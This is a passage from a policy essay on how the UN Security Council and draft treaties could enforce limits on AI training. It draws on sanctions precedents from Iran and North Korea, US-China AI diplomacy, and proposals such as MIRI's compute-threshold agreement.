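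Russia and China objected that the three European governments had broken the deal themselves, partly by keeping some sanctions on Iran, and had skipped its procedure for settling disputes. In the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*, Britain's representative answered that Resolution 2231 required only a participant's notification. That seems right, since paragraph 10 merely "encourages" states to use the dispute procedure, and paragraph 11 depends only on what the notifying state "believes". The complaint about European conduct is stronger. It resembles what the Europeans had told Washington in 2020, though they, unlike Washington, had not left the deal.

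On 18 October, China, Iran and Russia wrote to the Council that Resolution 2231 had expired. They hold that Iran is no longer under UN sanctions over its nuclear programme. The United Nations and most Council members hold that the sanctions are in force and will last until the Council repeals them, which any of the Western permanent members can veto.

### A sanctions committee without a chair

Snapback had protected the sanctions from a Russian veto, but not the committee and experts meant to oversee them, because the Council's sanctions committees work by consensus. According to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026), the restored committee on Iran still had no chair almost a year later. Guterres proposed members for the panel of experts, but Russia and China would not agree to appoint them, so the panel had no staff throughout its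 one-year mandate.

In June 2026 the Council had to vote on whether to hold a meeting on the subject at all. Eleven members voted in favour, China and Russia voted against, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. The Council split the same way on 17 September, when the United States proposed extending the panel's mandate for another year. This was a substantive decision, so the two votes against were vetoes. Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reports that the Russian delegation maintained that the Council had finished with the Iranian nuclear issue in October 2025.

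Each side also had less principled motives. The Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) reports that the American deputy ambassador, Jennifer Locetta, accused both countries of trying to stifle reports that would implicate them. The United States alleges that Russia bought short-range missiles from Iran and sent it attack helicopters in January 2026. Both transfers would breach resolutions that Russia had voted for. Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) reports that China explained its vote in the General Assembly debate that follows every veto, where its delegate blamed the American withdrawal from the nuclear deal and "two rounds of strikes against Iran in the midst of negotiations".

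That complaint was hard to dismiss, because the United States was asking the Council for impartial monitors in a country it was bombing.

### The bombing and the inspectors

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, the day after the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement, and American aircraft joined in on 22 June. The attackers called the twelve-day campaign self-defence, and the Security Council had not authorised it. On 28 February 2026 Israel and the United States attacked again, starting a much wider war, and killed the Supreme Leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, in the opening strikes. The United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June meant to end the war, but in early December 2026 they were still exchanging occasional strikes, talks had stalled, and an American naval blockade remained in place, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026).

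The June 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three Iranian enrichment plants known to be operating. Reports of strikes on nuclear facilities in the second war differ slightly. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) mentions hits, while a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports no major strikes since 2025. Both can be true if the later hits were small.

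The bombing also ended most of the inspections. Until June 2025 inspectors could still measure Iran's most highly enriched uranium, even though Iran had reduced their access elsewhere. They had recorded 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, estimated that this could be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further, but added that this did not mean Iran had a weapon. The agency's guidelines call for checking such material every month, but its inspectors have not checked it since the strikes, and Iran has not disclosed what happened to it. In the quarter before Grossi's November 2026 report, inspectors visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr.

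Inspectors have also never seen a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran told the IAEA about it on 12 June 2025, and the agency arranged to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material. Diplomats suspect that it is in a tunnel network that the attackers hit.

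Iran is still a member of the NPT and must still give the IAEA access under an agreement with no expiry date. It says it will comply once conditions allow. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) describes Iran's objections, which include Trump's public threats to bomb nuclear sites again and an American reward of up to $20 million for information about the programme. Iran told the agency's members that the United States, which sits on the board, would learn whatever the inspectors learned and might use it to choose targets. The four Western governments called this stonewalling, and Grossi sees no technical obstacle to a visit.

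Iran has an obvious interest in hiding its uranium, so its explanation deserves some suspicion. But the fear is reasonable, because an inspection report on a bombed country would list what survived.

Governments that bombed data centres to enforce an AI limit could destroy buildings and chips, which might delay a project by years. But they would probably also lose the inspectors, and with them any reliable idea of where the remaining chips and the trained models had gone. These would be harder to track than uranium, which is heavy and radioactive.

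### Ten rounds of sanctions on North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and announced its withdrawal in January 2003, the only state to have done so. It tested its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006. Five days later the Security Council unanimously ordered it to abandon its nuclear weapons and demanded that it retract its withdrawal. Unlike the treaty, the Council's order gave North Korea no right to withdraw. This is the clearest precedent for binding a state that leaves an AI agreement.

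The Council imposed or widened sanctions ten times in eleven years, and every vote was unanimous.

| Date | Resolution | What prompted it | Main addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | 1718 | First nuclear test | Bans on heavy arms, nuclear and missile goods, and luxuries |
| June 2009 | 1874 | Second nuclear test | A wider arms ban and a panel of experts |
| January 2013 | 2087 | Satellite launch | More names on the sanctions list |
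| March 2013 | 2094 | Third nuclear test | Limits on banking and transfers of cash |
| March 2016 | 2270 | Fourth nuclear test | Inspection of all cargo, and the first limits on mineral exports |
| November 2016 | 2321 | Fifth nuclear test | An annual ceiling on coal exports |
| June 2017 | 2356 | Missile tests | More names on the list |
| August 2017 | 2371 | Long-range missile tests | A complete ban on exports of coal, iron and seafood |
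| September 2017 | 2375 | Sixth nuclear test | A ban on textile exports and a ceiling on refined oil imports |
| December 2017 | 2397 | Another long-range missile test | A much lower oil ceiling, and expulsion of North Korean workers abroad |

For the first ten years the sanctions barely affected North Korea's ordinary trade, most of which was with China. The Chinese government disliked North Korea's nuclear weapons but feared a collapse on its border more, so it voted for sanctions it could tolerate. The sanctions of 2016 and 2017 did restrict ordinary trade, and North Korea's recorded exports fell by more than 80 per cent in 2018. That year its leader, Kim Jong Un, suspended long-range missile tests and met Trump. At their second summit, in Hanoi in February 2019, Kim offered to dismantle his main nuclear complex if the United States lifted most of the sanctions imposed since 2016, but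 Trump wanted more and refused.

No one can know whether Kim would have kept such a bargain, but his offer is still decent evidence that the sanctions hurt. But they did not stop the weapons programme, even in the years when all five permanent members backed them. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that North Korea had about fifty warheads and enough material for up to forty more.

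Iran and North Korea differed most in what they already had when the sanctions began. Iran had a few centrifuges and wanted to sell oil, so it could trade away an unfinished project. North Korea had tested a bomb before the first sanctions vote, and its leaders later saw Gaddafi, who gave up his nuclear programme in 2003, overthrown and killed in 2011. A state that had already trained a forbidden AI model would be in North Korea's position. The Security Council would be asking it to delete the model and could never be sure that no copy remained.

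### Russia's veto and the monitors outside the UN

In the December 2017 resolution the Council decided that it "will take action" to cut North Korea's oil imports further if the country launched another intercontinental missile. North Korea resumed such launches in 2022, and that May the United States proposed the cut. Thirteen members voted for it, but China and Russia vetoed it. In 2013 the Council had made Syria a similar promise of consequences over chemical weapons, which Russia later blocked. Both promises needed another vote to take effect, while the Iranian sanctions were able to return in 2025 because they did not need one.

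On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the annual renewal of the panel of experts on North Korea. Thirteen Security Council members voted for renewal and China abstained. The panel closed at the end of April. Russia had wanted the sanctions themselves to expire unless the Council renewed them, which would have let it end them with another veto. The other members refused, so the sanctions remain in force with no expiry date.

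By then Russia was no longer a neutral party. It was firing North Korean shells and missiles in Ukraine, in breach of an arms embargo it had voted for. Kenyon (2026), a blogger very critical of both Russia and China, notes in *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran* that the panel's last report documented Russian violations. Later that year North Korea sent Russia more than ten thousand soldiers.

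In October 2024 eleven governments, including the United States, Japan, South Korea, Britain, France and Germany, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue the panel's work outside the UN. Its first report, in May 2025, covered the arms trade between North Korea and Russia and estimated that North Korea had shipped up to nine million artillery and rocket rounds in 2024. No permanent member of the Security Council can shut the team down, and it can publish without anyone's approval. After the September 2026 veto on Iran, France promised to study how to keep enforcing those sanctions. A similar team is one possible way to do so.

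The old panel's eight experts included a Russian and a Chinese national, which made a finding against either country hard to dismiss as Western propaganda. Their presence also made the panel slower and more timid, and in 2018 the American ambassador accused Russia of pressing it to alter a report. All eleven governments in the new team are allies or close partners of the United States, so its findings may well be more candid but will persuade fewer undecided governments.

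### What lasted after the agreement ended

While the permanent members of the Security Council agreed, they made sanctions on Iran and North Korea binding on every UN member, tightened them repeatedly, and kept either country's protectors from openly offering it a way around them. They never managed this in Syria. The sanctions contributed to a verified cap on Iran's nuclear programme that held for about three and a half years. They also cut North Korea's trade drastically and won a pause in its long-range missile tests.

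The agreement among the major powers broke down for reasons that had little to do with nuclear weapons. Neither Russia nor China had come to favour an Iranian or North Korean bomb, but the United States had abandoned the Iran deal, and after 2022 Russia needed ammunition and allies. A shared fear of dangerous AI could prove just as weak a basis for cooperation if one of the governments that held it were fighting a war with ammunition from an unwilling state.

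After that, whether a measure lasted depended largely on what the Council had to do to continue it. Sanctions without an expiry date survived because repeal would have required votes that Russia and China could not get. The panels, which needed a fresh vote every year, ended at the first veto. The committee on Iran has no fixed term and still exists, but it needs consensus to choose a chair, so it does nothing. A snapback clause in an AI agreement would therefore give only partial protection if it covered only the penalties. The inspectors' budget, appointments and mandate would also need to continue unless the Council voted to stop them.

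Even then the penalties would depend on the exporters. China buys most of Iran's oil and considers the UN sanctions on Iran void. It also shares a long border with North Korea.

### A law for every state

Sanctions target one country, but in Resolution 1540, adopted unanimously on 28 April 2004, the Security Council gave orders to every country. It had recently emerged that Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had run a network selling centrifuge designs and parts to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A workshop in Malaysia had made some of the parts, apparently without breaking any Malaysian law. The NPT binds governments, and most of them had no law aimed at private traders in bomb components.

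Acting under Chapter VII, the Council ordered every state to prohibit anyone other than a government from making, acquiring or trafficking in nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to enforce the ban. States also had to guard sensitive materials and control their export. These duties had no expiry date and were not tied to any particular conflict.

Several governments objected that the Council is not a legislature. They argued that the Charter gives it power to deal with particular threats, while general rules for the future belong in treaties, which each state can read, amend and decline. India, then outside the Council, warned that the Council was taking over work that belonged to the wider membership. Pakistan, a Council member at the time, complained that fifteen states do not represent the world, and that five of them were writing rules about weapons they intended to keep. Pakistan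 still voted for the resolution after the sponsors softened it. The sponsors dropped language on intercepting ships at China's insistence and attached no penalties.

Defenders of Resolution 1540 argued that the danger was urgent, and that a treaty would have taken years and let the worst havens stay out. They also noted that the Security Council had already ordered every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism after the attacks of September 2001. Their legal argument has mostly prevailed, because states complied without conceding the principle that the Council can legislate for them. The Council has renewed the committee that oversees the resolution several times, including a unanimous vote in 2022 to extend it for ten years.

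Most states have complied, but often only partially. The Council asked for national reports within six months, but two years later about a third of the UN's members had still not sent one. By the early 2020s some 185 of the 193 had reported at least once. Many of the laws they described are incomplete, especially on biological weapons, and poorer states often lack the inspectors and laboratories to apply them. The committee offers advice and help with drafting but has never punished anyone.

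This model suits AI better than it suited nuclear weapons in one respect. Governments build nuclear weapons, and Resolution 1540 did not restrict their own programmes, whereas companies train most of the powerful AI models. The Council could order every state to license training runs above a compute threshold, so that developers could not escape their home country's rules by moving to a country that had none. Small states with no large data centres would lose nothing by passing such a law, and could copy most of it from a model text, as many did after 2004. The main weakness would be that a government could pass the law and then give its favourite company a licence.

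## AI at the Security Council, and where the United States and China stand

A Security Council order requiring countries to license AI training would change little in most of them, because very few have the computers to train a powerful model. Its effect would depend on the United States and China, and either of them can veto it.

### Where the chips and data centres are

Published counts are incomplete, but they show the United States and China in the lead. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, catalogued about 500 AI supercomputers and estimated that in March 2025 the United States had roughly 75 per cent of their combined computing power and China 15 per cent. The catalogue covered perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's total, and Chinese companies have reason not to disclose their machines, so China's true share may be higher. Stanford University's *AI Index* counted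 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and 3 from European ones. Both counts are dated, given how fast AI changes, but no third country has caught up since.

Researchers at Oxford University found in 2025 that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI. American and Chinese companies ran more than 90 per cent of those that outside customers could rent, so even a data centre in Brazil or Malaysia often has an American or Chinese operator.

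The other three permanent members have vetoes but far less computing power. France has Mistral, the best-known European developer. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. Russia has a few developers, but Western sanctions have made it hard for them to buy advanced chips.

Chip production involves more countries. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that developers use for training, and TSMC in Taiwan makes them. South Korean companies supply much of the memory, and only ASML, a Dutch company, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands have no veto, and Taiwan is not a UN member. Taiwan has applied the Council's sanctions anyway, cutting off all trade with North Korea in 2017, and would probably apply a Council embargo on AI chips if Washington supported it.

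The United States has also extended its own rules abroad, claiming authority since 2022 over advanced chips made in other countries with American technology. On 16 November 2026 its Commerce Department again tightened restrictions on China, including on chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The most advanced Nvidia chip China can buy under licence is the H200, from the company's second tier.

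The United States can already put pressure on most states that have no veto. American companies are building a huge data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, for example, and its chips need American licences. If the United Arab Emirates refused a cap on training, Washington could withhold the chips without asking the Council. A Council order would also legally bar Chinese companies from supplying chips instead. That would matter little while China is short of good chips itself, but more as its industry improves. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, has said China is "probably many years behind", but he was defending his own government's restrictions. He also said that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips.

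### Three debates and no resolution

The Security Council held its first formal debate on AI on 18 July 2023, under a British presidency. Secretary-General António Guterres supported creating a UN body for AI, with the IAEA as one model. Russia's delegate doubted that the subject belonged in the Council and wanted experts to discuss it elsewhere, for years if necessary. The United States convened the second debate on 19 December 2024, when President Joe Biden's administration still favoured international rules on AI.

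South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired the third meeting on 24 September 2025. *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that Lee and the British deputy prime minister, David Lammy, called for formal measures to control the military use of AI. Pakistan's defence minister said that its conflict with India that May was the first in which one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous weapons against another. Other speakers were more concerned about who owned AI than about AI itself. The Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, recorded warnings about "digital colonialism" from Guyana and Somalia, and Algeria's objection to Africa becoming a "lab rat" for new technology.

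None of these debates produced a binding measure, and even the most ambitious practical proposals were modest. Slovenia wanted regular briefings on how AI affects international security. Guyana suggested using AI to monitor whether states carry out the Council's resolutions.

On 31 December 2025, the last day of its two-year term, Slovenia issued a joint statement with Denmark, France and Greece promising to "remain seized of the implications of AI" for the Council's work. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center thinks it is useful that the statement doesn't mention governance, because interested members can keep raising AI without a quarrel over whether the Council has any authority to govern it. She may be right, but four of the fifteen members signed the statement, and France was the only permanent member to do so. In 1992, by contrast, the Council's president spoke for every member when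 declaring that the spread of weapons of mass destruction threatened the peace.

The Council returned to the subject on 2 September 2026 with an informal interactive dialogue, which is not an official session and cannot adopt anything. The dialogue covered practical uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflicts, the part of the subject on which members disagree least.

The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict* finds more value in the debates. It argues that by repeatedly endorsing ideas such as "meaningful human control", states are gradually building customary law, which binds them because they act alike and believe that the law requires it. Debates can make a position embarrassing to abandon, but the United States changed its position on international governance between the second and third debates, less than a year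 apart, and suffered no obvious penalty.

### When AI would be a "threat to the peace"

The Council has never found that AI threatens the peace, the kind of finding Article 39 requires before any enforcement. The NYU analysis lists five gaps in the Council's work, one of which is that the Council has not worked out what Article 39 means for AI. The other four are that it lacks regular access to technical experts, does not consistently consider AI when it discusses particular countries, struggles to establish who is responsible for harm involving AI, and has fallen behind the rest of the UN in using AI itself.

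Most of that analysis concerns AI in conflict, such as automated targeting, cyberattacks and disinformation. Attribution is the difficulty in these cases, because the Council's founders designed it to deal with identifiable culprits and an AI-assisted attack may not have one. By contrast, responsibility for a forbidden training run is fairly clear, since the data centre has an address and an owner, but nobody has yet been harmed.

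The Council has several precedents for finding a threat in such a case, and they differ in how well they fit.

If a state used AI to attack another, the Council would not need to decide anything about AI, because the attack itself would be the threat.

If the danger lay in the model itself, the nearest precedent would be the 1992 statement on weapons of mass destruction. Governments agreed on that statement easily, partly because everybody knew what a nuclear weapon was and a treaty had restricted such weapons for more than twenty years. They have no comparable agreement about which AI models are dangerous. The Council could cite a compute threshold, but it would go out of date as developers learned to train equally capable models with fewer calculations. The Council would have to vote to revise it, and a permanent member could veto the revision.

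A third possibility is an accident, such as an AI system that its developers can no longer control and that damages computer networks in other countries. In September 2014 the Council declared the Ebola epidemic in West Africa a threat to international peace and security, which shows that it can find a threat where no one intended harm. But the governments of Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone wanted outside help, and the resolution imposed no penalties on them. It is therefore a much better precedent for declaring an AI accident a threat than for compelling anyone to act.

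Climate change is the least encouraging precedent. In December 2021 twelve members voted for a draft resolution that would have made the security effects of climate change a regular part of the Council's work. Russia vetoed it, India voted against, and China abstained. Russia argued that other UN bodies already handled the subject, and it says the same about AI. The Stimson Center reports that Russia has long held that the Council would duplicate work in Geneva and in the General Assembly.

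The Council would also need evidence. IAEA inspectors supplied it on Iran, but AI has no equivalent agency, so evidence against a training run would probably come from a rival state's intelligence services, most likely those of the United States or China.

The question may stay open until something goes badly wrong. After the September 2001 attacks, the Council took seventeen days to order every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism, a step few governments would have accepted that summer. An AI disaster that frightened Washington and Beijing equally could produce a finding just as fast. The NYU analysis favours having the Council clarify its thinking in advance, which seems wise because a text that diplomats write in two weeks is likely to be vague about who may do what. But it also concedes that the permanent members lack the consensus needed even to create a new committee or agenda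 item on AI.

### What Washington refuses and what it has agreed to

At the September 2025 debate, Michael Kratsios, President Donald Trump's science adviser, said the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies" to take central control of AI or govern it globally.

Trump repeated this on 19 November 2026, at the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) in Shenzhen. He called AI "almost completely good", with some bad elements that needed careful management, and then said that his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and would not allow it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026). (He calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, and his officials now do too.) The word "globalist" limits the objection to rules from abroad. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026),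 which relied on White House pool reports, gives the phrase as "robust regulation", which would also cover strict American laws. The Associated Press report *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026) also has "globalist", so he probably said that.

The administration did not soften its refusal in those fourteen months, but it did become willing to discuss AI with China. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) credited the May meeting with moving AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks between the two governments. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum of American specialists, was more doubtful about what the newly announced channels would deliver.

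During Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), on the news site ChinaTechNews, prints both official statements, which are almost identical. The White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) use "AI" throughout.

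Some commentators compared the incident channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that the governments had not made clear which incidents would call for its use or what they would have to tell each other. The channel is a kind of reporting, but each government still decides whether it has anything to report. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) still thought such steps useful, because working groups can keep a dispute from escalating.

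In Shenzhen the two leaders went a little further. Bessent told an interviewer that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. In the same interview he described the rule as covering "any military decisions" and as covering only the launch of a "major military operation", which would leave out a great deal of ordinary targeting. The agreement extends one from November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans and not AI should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is a loose rule, the first on AI that this administration has accepted from a rival, and neither side can check whether the other keeps it.

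Bessent insisted that competition would not affect the promise, but he said in the same interview that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A government that thinks this way has a strong reason to refuse any cap on its own training runs, and would suspect that a Chinese proposal for one was a trick. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes warm scenes between the two leaders alongside unresolved disputes over chips. They were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

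### China and the United Nations

China says the UN should lead AI governance. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supported discussions at the UN on creating an international institution to govern AI, and asked states to respect one another's sovereignty and laws when they supply AI abroad. In 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as a possible headquarters. In July 2026 China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai (Asia Times, 2026). Xi called for AI to stay under human control on the same day that Trump spoke against globalist regulation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

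This makes China sound like the natural sponsor of an international authority, but its position may also be an easy one to hold. While Washington refuses global rules, China can support them without having to open a data centre to anyone, and its support wins it goodwill from governments that resent American control of chips. Its stress on sovereignty suggests that it wants each state to apply the rules at home. China has long taken a similar line at the Council, accepting that governments have duties to their people but remaining wary of letting outsiders enforce them.

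Some evidence suggests that China is sincere about talks. It continued the bilateral dialogue while the United States tightened chip restrictions, and called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). There is less evidence that it is sincere about binding rules. In February 2026, about a third of the governments at a conference in Spain signed a non-binding declaration on responsible military AI, but neither China nor the United States did.

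### The UN panel and the Manchester Compact

Outside the Council, the UN has two advisory bodies on AI, both created by the General Assembly in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty members, who serve as individuals, and writes an annual report that must be relevant to policy but must not prescribe it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance has sessions in 2026 and 2027. Neither body's mandate covers military AI.

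The United States opposed even this step. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel has no right to enter a laboratory or demand a company's records, so it will depend on published research and on what developers volunteer. It could still help the Council indirectly. If a future draft resolution declared a certain kind of AI system a threat to the peace, a finding by forty scientists from many countries would be harder to dismiss than an American or Chinese intelligence briefing.

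Britain is seeking an agreement on AI through a smaller group, the G20 group of the largest economies. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham wanted nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He plans to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek, in 2027, a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and the beneficial use of AI.

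The G20 has an advantage over the Council because it includes all five permanent members along with India, Japan, South Korea and Saudi Arabia, and no country has a formal veto. But in practice it works by consensus, and its declarations are not legally binding. The announcement's promise of independent checks comes closest to inspection, but it did not settle who would do the checking. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wanted international principles before a dedicated British AI law, which a parliamentary committee had requested in September. Britain would therefore be asking others to accept checks that it has not yet imposed on its own developers.

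### Talks, rules and enforcement

Governments often say they support "international cooperation on AI", but the phrase can refer to very different levels of commitment. A state that agrees to talks commits some of its officials' time. If it agrees to rules, it accepts limits but applies them itself. If it agrees to enforcement, it lets outsiders decide whether it has complied, and perhaps penalise it.

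| | Talks | Rules | Outside enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | With China, yes; votes against UN bodies | One principle on military decisions; rejects global regulation | Rejects it |
| China | Yes, preferably through the UN | Supports them in principle, with sovereignty intact | Has not offered it |
| Russia | Yes, but not in the Council | Prefers existing forums | Has not offered it |
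| United Kingdom | Yes, including in the Council | Proposes the Manchester Compact | Proposes "independent checks", with the checker undecided |
| France | Yes, including in the Council | Bound by the European Union's AI Act | Accepts it from the European Commission for civilian AI |

France is the exception in the last column. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand information from companies that supply general-purpose models in the EU, evaluate the models, and fine the companies. France agreed although it had worried about the effect on Mistral. It helped write the law, it has votes and judges in the institutions that apply it, and leaving the EU would hurt it far more than obeying. The Security Council could not offer the United States or China a similar bargain, because they already have a veto there and neither would lose a market by refusing.

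American policy is less consistent than Kratsios made it sound. Washington will not let an international body supervise AI, yet it uses export rules to control which chips data centres abroad may have and, increasingly, which customers may use them. Other governments had no vote on those rules but tolerate them because they want the chips. This gives Washington more practical control over AI in other countries than any UN body has.

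## Draft AI treaties and the states that refuse them

Governments have not negotiated a treaty that caps AI training, so the drafts come from researchers. The fullest is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute's leaders expect AI much smarter than people to kill everyone if developers build it with today's methods. The draft includes articles on states that never join and states that leave.

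### Two thresholds and two vetoes

The draft bans artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system for that, so the draft relies on compute thresholds. Parties would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller ones unrestricted. The upper limit is low enough that between 50 and 100 models had already passed it by mid-2025, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which used about three times that much compute.

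Parties would have 120 days to find and register their chips. Any cluster more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared building open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one, so a hidden cluster of that size would have little use. Monitors would also track new chips from the factory onwards.

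The draft also bans research into more efficient training. It uses an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run of about 10^23 operations could, within two years, match a run of 10^24 today, and the cap would soon do little to limit what AI systems can do.

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its only members at first. They would have to agree on every decision, and each could veto the technical staff. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve, on site and in writing, any run above the lower threshold in any member state. France and Britain, which have vetoes in the Security Council, would have no veto under the agreement. Amendments would bind every party once the United States and China agreed, whereas even the five permanent members of the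 Security Council need four more votes to pass a resolution.

Scher and colleagues argue that this reflects who holds power over AI, and leave room for more members. They concede that the permanent members would join only if the agreement suited their security and economic interests.

The two vetoes recreate much of the Security Council's problem. A surprise inspection would need both members' approval, so either could refuse one at its own sites. The draft partly compensates by letting each member monitor the other through its intelligence services. But the budget and the choice of director also need both votes, so either member could leave the inspectorate without money or a director, much as the Security Council's committee on Iran has no chair. The director could tighten a threshold in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both members approved it. As with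 the Syrian crossings, the expiry date would favour whichever member wanted less enforcement.

### What would happen to a state that refused

Members could not sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to non-members, which could still rent computing power in member countries under supervision. The ban is partly an incentive to join, because only members could lawfully buy chips in large quantities.

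If there were credible evidence that any state, member or not, was breaking the limits in pursuit of superintelligence, members would normally try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council first. After that, or immediately in an emergency, Article XII would let any single member take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

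This article has safeguards that the Security Council left out of its Libya resolution. The attacker may not use the operation to change the regime, and must publish its targets and its conditions for stopping. But the Executive Council would review the action only afterwards, and could find fault with it only if the United States and China both voted to do so. Either country could therefore block a finding against itself.

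The draft also treats any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so an attacker would need to prove only the size of the run. That is reasonable between states that have accepted the rule, but states outside the treaty have not accepted it.

The legal basis offered for these attacks is Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers would extend this right to an attack that is about to happen. But a training run is not an attack, and the state conducting it may not intend one. In the closest precedent, Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and called it self-defence. The Security Council condemned the strike unanimously, with the United States voting in favour.

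Members of an AI treaty can give up their own right to complain if force is used against them, but a state that refuses to join keeps the UN Charter's protection against force. Article 103 of the Charter also puts Charter obligations above those in any other treaty.

Scher and colleagues cite the June 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent for Protective Actions. Those strikes ended most inspections there. The draft treaty says an attack should stop once the coalition has verified that the threat is gone, but verification after a bombing could take years.

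A member could leave with twelve months' notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters, and would remain open to attack. The paper acknowledges that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear weapons programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suggests that the two powers could go further and install switches to shut down each other's chips. Without a mechanism like this, it is hard to imagine the United States dismantling its data centres in order to leave.

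### Milder drafts

Other proposals would require less. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares earlier proposals and finds suggested compute thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. It proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would require audits of a developer's models, security and management above a compute threshold. A network of government AI safety institutes could order a pause if it judged the risks unacceptable.

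A second group of proposals copies the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate. Chesterman (2021) thinks the IAEA's best idea was its bargain, in which states without nuclear weapons got help with peaceful nuclear technology and states with them kept their advantage. Backovsky and Bryson, in *Going Nuclear?*, give more credit to the agency's independent staff.

The most recent design came from the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva in July 2026. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026) proposes binding rules only for the very largest models, and would leave the rest to voluntary cooperation and national law. The proposal is modelled on bank regulation after 2008, when governments agreed on common standards for banks whose failure could endanger the whole system. In return for the binding rules, poorer countries would get computing power and open models they could adapt.

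| Draft | What the limits apply to | Who decides | Main pressure on states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10^22 operations, with a ban above 10^24 | The United States and China | Loss of chips, sanctions, force |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Training above a compute threshold | A network of AI safety institutes | An order to pause |
| Chesterman | Dangerous uses of AI | An agency like the IAEA | Access to technology |
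| Stauffacher | Models above 10^26 to 10^27 operations with exceptional abilities | A treaty, with UN scientists reviewing the threshold | Access to computing power and open models |

Chesterman accepts that enforcement is the biggest hurdle in international law, and points out that stricter rules would attract fewer states, which is a good argument for the milder drafts. Stauffacher notes that 118 countries belong to none of the main international AI initiatives, and many of them might join to get access. But a country able to train a model with 10^26 operations already has the chips, so the offer of access is least attractive to the states whose models the binding rules would cover.

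### Three unwilling states

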